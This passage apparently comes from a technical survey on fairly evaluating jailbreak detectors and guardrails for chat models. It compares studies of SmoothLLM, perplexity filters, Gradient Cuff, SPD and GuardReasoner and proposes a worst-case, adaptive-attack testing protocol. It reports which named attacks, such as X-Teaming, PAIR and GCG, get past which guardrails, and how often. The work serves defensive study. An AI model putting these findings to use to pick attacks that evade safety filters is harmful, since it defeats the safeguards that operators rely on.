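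At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it was better at finding new kinds of attack, such as GCG suffixes. The 4.1% covers only jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, so it leaves out those that the first stage would have missed. Piet and colleagues argue that a widely used jailbreak will eventually produce a reply that the first stage catches. That is much less likely for a jailbreak that one attacker keeps private and uses only a few times.

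## Comparing detectors on equal footing

Two papers tested the same detectors and reached very different results. Candogan and colleagues report that SmoothLLM raised false alarms on 57.75% of ordinary instructions sent to Llama 2, while Hu and colleagues report 0.4% on the same model. Perplexity filtering caught 100% of PAIR prompts on Vicuna in the first paper and 24% in the second. The table shows how the tests differed.

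| | Candogan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM copies per prompt | 10 | 110 |
| Characters changed in each copy | 10% | 20% |
| Benign test prompts | 400 AlpacaEval instructions and 2,000 factual questions | 100 Chatbot Arena requests |
| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity threshold | highest value among plain harmful requests | set for 5% false alarms |
| Vicuna version | 13B | 7B |
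| Attack prompts | only those that had already worked | all |
| Model's own refusals | excluded, since every attack had worked | counted as detections |

### SmoothLLM's false alarms

The number of copies can't explain the gap. If all the prompts were alike, a false-alarm rate of 57.75% with ten copies and ties counted as refusals would mean that the model refused about 48% of the altered copies. At that rate, using 110 copies would still cause false alarms on about 39% of prompts. Changing more characters should raise the false-alarm rate, because the model is more likely to apologise that it can't understand the question.

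On Vicuna, SmoothLLM caught 99.7% of GCG prompts in Candogan and colleagues' test and flagged 12.5% of the AlpacaEval instructions. In Hu and colleagues' test, it caught 55.6% of GCG prompts and flagged no benign ones. SmoothLLM thus flagged more attacks and more benign prompts in the first test, much as it would with a lower threshold. The two tests may differ less in how well SmoothLLM separated attacks from benign prompts than in how readily it flagged any prompt.

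The choice of refusal phrases, the system prompt and the temperature could each have this effect. Both groups searched the replies for refusal phrases, but perhaps not the same ones. Hu and colleagues list eight, such as "I cannot", while Candogan and colleagues used the list in JailbreakBench, a public test suite. Neither group varied these settings one at a time, so the exact cause is unknown.

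Candogan and colleagues ran one experiment that changed only the judge. When Llama Guard replaced the phrase search, SmoothLLM's false alarms on Llama 2 fell from 57.75% to zero, while its detection rate for GCG stayed at 99.75%. But that zero may not be a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Llama Guard classifies replies by whether they are harmful, and both refusals and ordinary answers are harmless, so its verdicts alone can't separate a GCG prompt whose altered copies the model refuses from a benign prompt whose copies it answers. The 99.75% is probably the share of attacks that no longer produced a harmful reply, and the zero is probably the share of benign prompts that did produce one.

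The false positive rate also depends on the benign prompts and the target model. With the search for refusal phrases, SmoothLLM flagged 90.7% of factual questions on Llama 2 but 2.75% of AlpacaEval instructions on Llama 3. A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee good answers, because a garbled prompt can get a polite but useless reply that the phrase search counts as a success. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut Llama 2's AlpacaEval score from 53.2 to 14.1.

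### Perplexity filtering and PAIR

None of the differences in the table explains the conflict over perplexity filtering. Hu and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5.8% of benign prompts on Vicuna. Candogan and colleagues' threshold flagged less than 3% of either benign set, so it was probably harder to exceed and should have caught fewer PAIR prompts. The difference in scoring rules widens the conflict, because Hu and colleagues' 24% includes prompts that the model refused on its own, and the filter's share is smaller.

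Model size isn't the reason either. Lin and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, the version Candogan and colleagues used, and PAIR succeeded 69% of the time with or without the filter.

The 100% is also unlikely to be a misprint. Candogan and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.59 for the filter on Vicuna. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, which they calculate from rates. The score would be 0.59 if the filter caught all 150 PAIR prompts and about 0.40 if it caught none, so the 100% must have been in the data behind the summary. An error in how they formatted or scored those prompts seems more likely than a real effect, because the PAIR examples they print are fluent English. Averaging the two results would therefore be wrong, because the lower one has independent support.

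### Testing only attacks that worked

The two scoring rules measure different things. Suppose a model refuses a share r of attack prompts unaided, and a detector catches a share d of the rest. A test that counts both kinds of refusal reports

combined refusal rate = r + (1 − r) · d

If a detector's score also counts the attacks that the model refuses unaided, a detector that catches half of the remaining attacks would score 60% on a model that refuses 20% of attacks and 95% on a model that refuses 90%.

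Given Vicuna's own refusal rate of 23.3%, the formula converts Hu and colleagues' averages into rough detection rates for the attacks that would have worked:

| Detector on Vicuna | Combined refusal rate | Share of working attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 74.3% | 66% |
| SmoothLLM | 41.3% | 23% |
| Perplexity filter | 40.1% | 22% |

Counting the model's own refusals made the detectors look more alike than they were. Gradient Cuff's combined rate, which includes those refusals, is 1.8 times SmoothLLM's, but Gradient Cuff stopped about 2.8 times as many working attacks.

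Lin and colleagues use both scoring rules, and their results agree. Their detector detects 65% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on Vicuna-13B, so attack success should fall from 75% to 0.75 × 0.35, or 26%, which is the figure they report.

Testing only successful prompts also has a drawback, because each target model ends up with a different set of attacks, and a model that resists most attacks leaves only a few unusual prompts to test. A report should therefore give the undefended success rate alongside the detection rate, so readers can convert one measure into the other.

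### What to hold equal

Rankings of detectors can be misleading unless their false-alarm rates are similar. With its usual 5% ceiling on false alarms, Gradient Cuff refused 88.3% of attacks on Llama 2 and flagged 2.2% of benign prompts. Safe-Decoding, which uses a copy of the model trained on refusals to steer its replies, refused 95.5% of attacks but also 8% of benign prompts. When Hu and colleagues raised Gradient Cuff's ceiling in another test, it refused 96.8% of attacks with a 7% false-alarm rate, so Safe-Decoding's apparent advantage disappears when the false-alarm rates are similar.

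Combined scores don't solve this problem. SPD has an F1 score of 0.91 on Vicuna, but that score gives attacks and benign prompts equal weight. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 score of about 0.016. Candogan and colleagues also plot the full trade-off between detection and false alarms on Llama 2, where SPD still leads. This plot is better evidence than results at one default threshold per detector, though the attacks are still fixed.

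Query budgets should match too, in one stated unit. Hu and colleagues' equal-budget test did this for calls but left the false-alarm rates unequal.

Comparisons should also allow attackers equal effort. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review and test jailbreak guardrails, which are detectors and other filters that operators add to a chat model. They ran the TAP attack to a depth of five and kept five candidate prompts at each level. Hu and colleagues used ten for both, which allows roughly four times as many candidates. A guardrail tested with the smaller search will probably look better even if it is no more robust.

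Judging an attack requires knowing its objective as well as its number of rounds. Candogan and colleagues' appendix describes a version of GCG that tries to jailbreak Llama 2 while keeping the model's output close to the average output for benign prompts. It never succeeded in 500 rounds, while ordinary GCG usually needed 20 to 300. However, ordinary GCG prompts had distances of 0.2 to 0.5 from that average, already within the benign range of 0.03 to 0.62. The added goal was therefore unnecessary, and the attack never targeted SPD's classifier, so its failure is little evidence of how hard SPD is to evade.

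A comparison can also hide the advantage a detector gains from training on the attacks. SPD trains on the kinds of attack in its test set, whereas SmoothLLM trains on none. As a control, Candogan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on SPD's examples to classify prompts by their text. It detected 59% of PAIR prompts on Vicuna, compared with 17% for SmoothLLM, so training examples alone can greatly improve detection. It detected no AutoDAN prompts, partly because many exceeded its input limit.

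A fairer test would leave a whole family of attacks out of training. It should also put all prompts that share a suffix or prefix in the same set, either training or test. Candogan and colleagues made 1,528 AutoDAN prompts from 619 prefixes, so a random split can put the same prefix in both sets.

The detectors should also have the same access to the target model, or the report should rank them separately by access. Lin and colleagues' detector caught all the PAIR prompts on Vicuna-13B when it could alter embeddings, but 72% when it could alter only the text. Comparing the first figure with a text-only detector's would partly measure the benefit of access to embeddings.

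Finally, a comparison should use the same judge of attack success for every detector. A phrase search, Llama Guard and GPT-4 can disagree about a reply, and changing the judge reversed the ranking of Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM on Llama 2. Human reviewers should check a sample of the verdicts, particularly for defences that alter the prompt and so produce unusual replies.

### How many prompts a test needs

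Hu and colleagues found no false alarms for SmoothLLM on Vicuna in 100 benign prompts. That doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. In general, after n benign prompts with no false alarms, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Benign prompts, no false alarms | The true rate could be as high as |
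|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Hu and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds, but every run used the same 100 prompts. The repeated runs measure the detector's randomness on those prompts, not how it would classify other users' requests. Hu and colleagues also report a standard error of zero for SmoothLLM on Vicuna, but the usual formula gives zero whenever a sample contains no false alarms, however small the sample is.

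Setting a threshold takes even more data than checking one. With 100 benign prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on one or two extreme scores. A few unusual prompts could change the threshold a lot, and with it the detection rate.

Attack samples are often too small to compare detectors with similar detection rates. With 100 attack prompts and a detection rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A tester needs about 1,250 prompts per detector to reliably distinguish one that catches 70% of attacks from one that catches 75%. Running both detectors on the same prompts reduces the number needed. Adaptive attacks produce different prompts for each detector, but the tester can at least start from the same harmful requests.

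### The attack behind the average

An attacker doesn't choose attacks at random, so an average over attacks can make a detector look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations with nine attacks on Llama 3-8B. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons in writing before it judges a prompt, had the lowest average attack success. Prompt Guard, from Meta, is a much smaller classifier than GuardReasoner.

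| Guardrail | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 91.0% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 92.0% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 64.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 91.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 89.3% |

X-Teaming produces the highest figure in every row except SmoothLLM's. It uses several language models to plan an attack over a conversation and revise it after each reply. GuardReasoner almost halved the average but gave no measurable protection against X-Teaming. Only Gradient Cuff clearly reduced the worst case, and the strongest attack against it still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time. With 100 requests per attack, the differences among the other worst cases are too small to rank them.

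One odd result can also distort an average. SmoothLLM is the only guardrail here that did worse on average than no guardrail, because it raised ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7% to 89.3%. That may be a scoring error, since SmoothLLM shouldn't make a conversation so much more dangerous. Without ActorAttack, SmoothLLM's average attack success rate is 23.0%, slightly better than the perplexity filter's 24.0%.

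### What existing evaluations leave out

Wang and colleagues' evaluation covers more of the trade-off than most. They measure attack success and, separately, the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, which helps to show how much protection comes from the target model. They also measure added delay, extra graphics memory and false alarms. Half of their benign tests use OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, and one guardrail flagged 22% of those prompts.

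Their leaderboard rescales these five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A guardrail that never flagged anything would average about 0.68, higher than seven of the 13 real guardrails, including both versions of GuardReasoner. It would score at or near 1 for delay, memory and false alarms, about 0.39 for attack success because Llama 3 refuses many attacks unaided, and zero for the pass rate. Prompt Guard ranks first although it lets 60% of the attacks through.

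The delay and memory figures also need care. Wang and colleagues measure delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it. A benign prompt that the guardrail wrongly rejects needs no reply, so false alarms can make a guardrail look faster. Wang and colleagues also report almost no extra memory for Gradient Cuff, while Hu and colleagues measured 16 gigabytes. Running the queries one after another instead of in batches might explain the difference.

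Tests of the same detector on the same benign prompts can still disagree. Lin and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 38% for GuardReasoner on AlpacaEval. In Wang and colleagues' tests on those prompts, GuardReasoner's rate was at most 8.3%, since that was the highest rate for any detector (Gradient Cuff). A fair comparison therefore needs shared code and settings as well as shared prompts.

| Evaluation | False-alarm rates | Cost | Attacks adapted to each detector |
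|---|---|---|---|
| Candogan and colleagues | default thresholds, plus full curves on Llama 2 | calls and seconds | none in the comparison |
| Hu and colleagues | capped at 5% for Gradient Cuff | calls, seconds and memory | three, designed for Gradient Cuff |
| Lin and colleagues | measured, not matched | number of searches | two |
| Wang and colleagues | measured, not matched | seconds and memory | three of nine |

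The three attacks in the last row, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, revise their prompts after seeing the protected model's replies. The other six used the same prompts against every guardrail on a given model. None of the four evaluations adapts the attacks again at each query budget, so they can't measure how much robustness an extra query adds.

### A protocol for cost and robustness

A test that answers this question has to repeat the whole attack for every setting of the detector:

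1. Choose several query budgets and state the unit, such as calls limited to ten tokens.
2. At each budget, use one set of benign prompts to fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 1%, and check it on a second set.
3. Run several different attacks against the detector at that exact setting, with the same attacker budget for each detector.
4. Count the harmful requests that each attack can get answered without the detector, and find the share that it can't get answered with the detector on.
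5. Plot the lowest of these shares, the worst-case detection rate, against the cost.

The prompts that an adaptive attack returns have already passed the detector once. Step 4 counts requests instead of retesting those prompts, so it measures whether the attacker eventually got an answer.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Detector A reads the model's activations and gains little from extra altered copies of the input. Detector B checks whether altering the input restores the model's refusal. Both have a 1% false-alarm rate at every query budget.

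| Query budget | A, suffix attack | A, rewriting attack | A, worst case | B, suffix attack | B, rewriting attack | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 62% | 58% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 60% | 66% | 60% | 92% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 61% | 68% | 61% | 97% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 61% | 69% | 61% | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The worst-case curves cross between five and 20 queries. For an operator limited to five, A is the better choice because it does better in the worst case, although B has the higher average, 66% against 63%. At 20 queries, B is ahead by three points, which a small test couldn't detect. Increasing B's queries fivefold, from 20 to 100, stops another 8% of attacks.

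Readapting the attack at every budget makes a large difference to such a table. If the tester tuned the rewriting attack to B at five queries and reused those prompts at 100, B might appear to stop 90% of them, compared with 72% when the attack is readapted to 100 queries.

Choosing the worst attack by its measured success rate also slightly overstates its true rate. Suppose nine attacks all have a true success rate of 20%. With 100 requests per attack, the highest of the nine measured rates will average about 26%. The tester can avoid this by identifying the worst attack on half of the requests and measuring its success on the other half.

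Comparisons should also vary the attacker's budget, because a detector may withstand 60 attempts per request but fail against 6,000. For white-box attacks, equal computation is a better standard than equal rounds, because counting rounds ignores any extra computation the detector forces on the attacker in each one.

The protocol requires a lot of computation for detectors that make many queries. An attack with 60 attempts on each of 100 requests makes 6,000 attempts, which take up to 600,000 detector queries at a budget of 100, compared with 156,000 for the budgets of 1, 5 and 20 combined. A tester with limited computing time could run the smaller budgets first, then use fewer requests at the largest one and report the wider margin of error.
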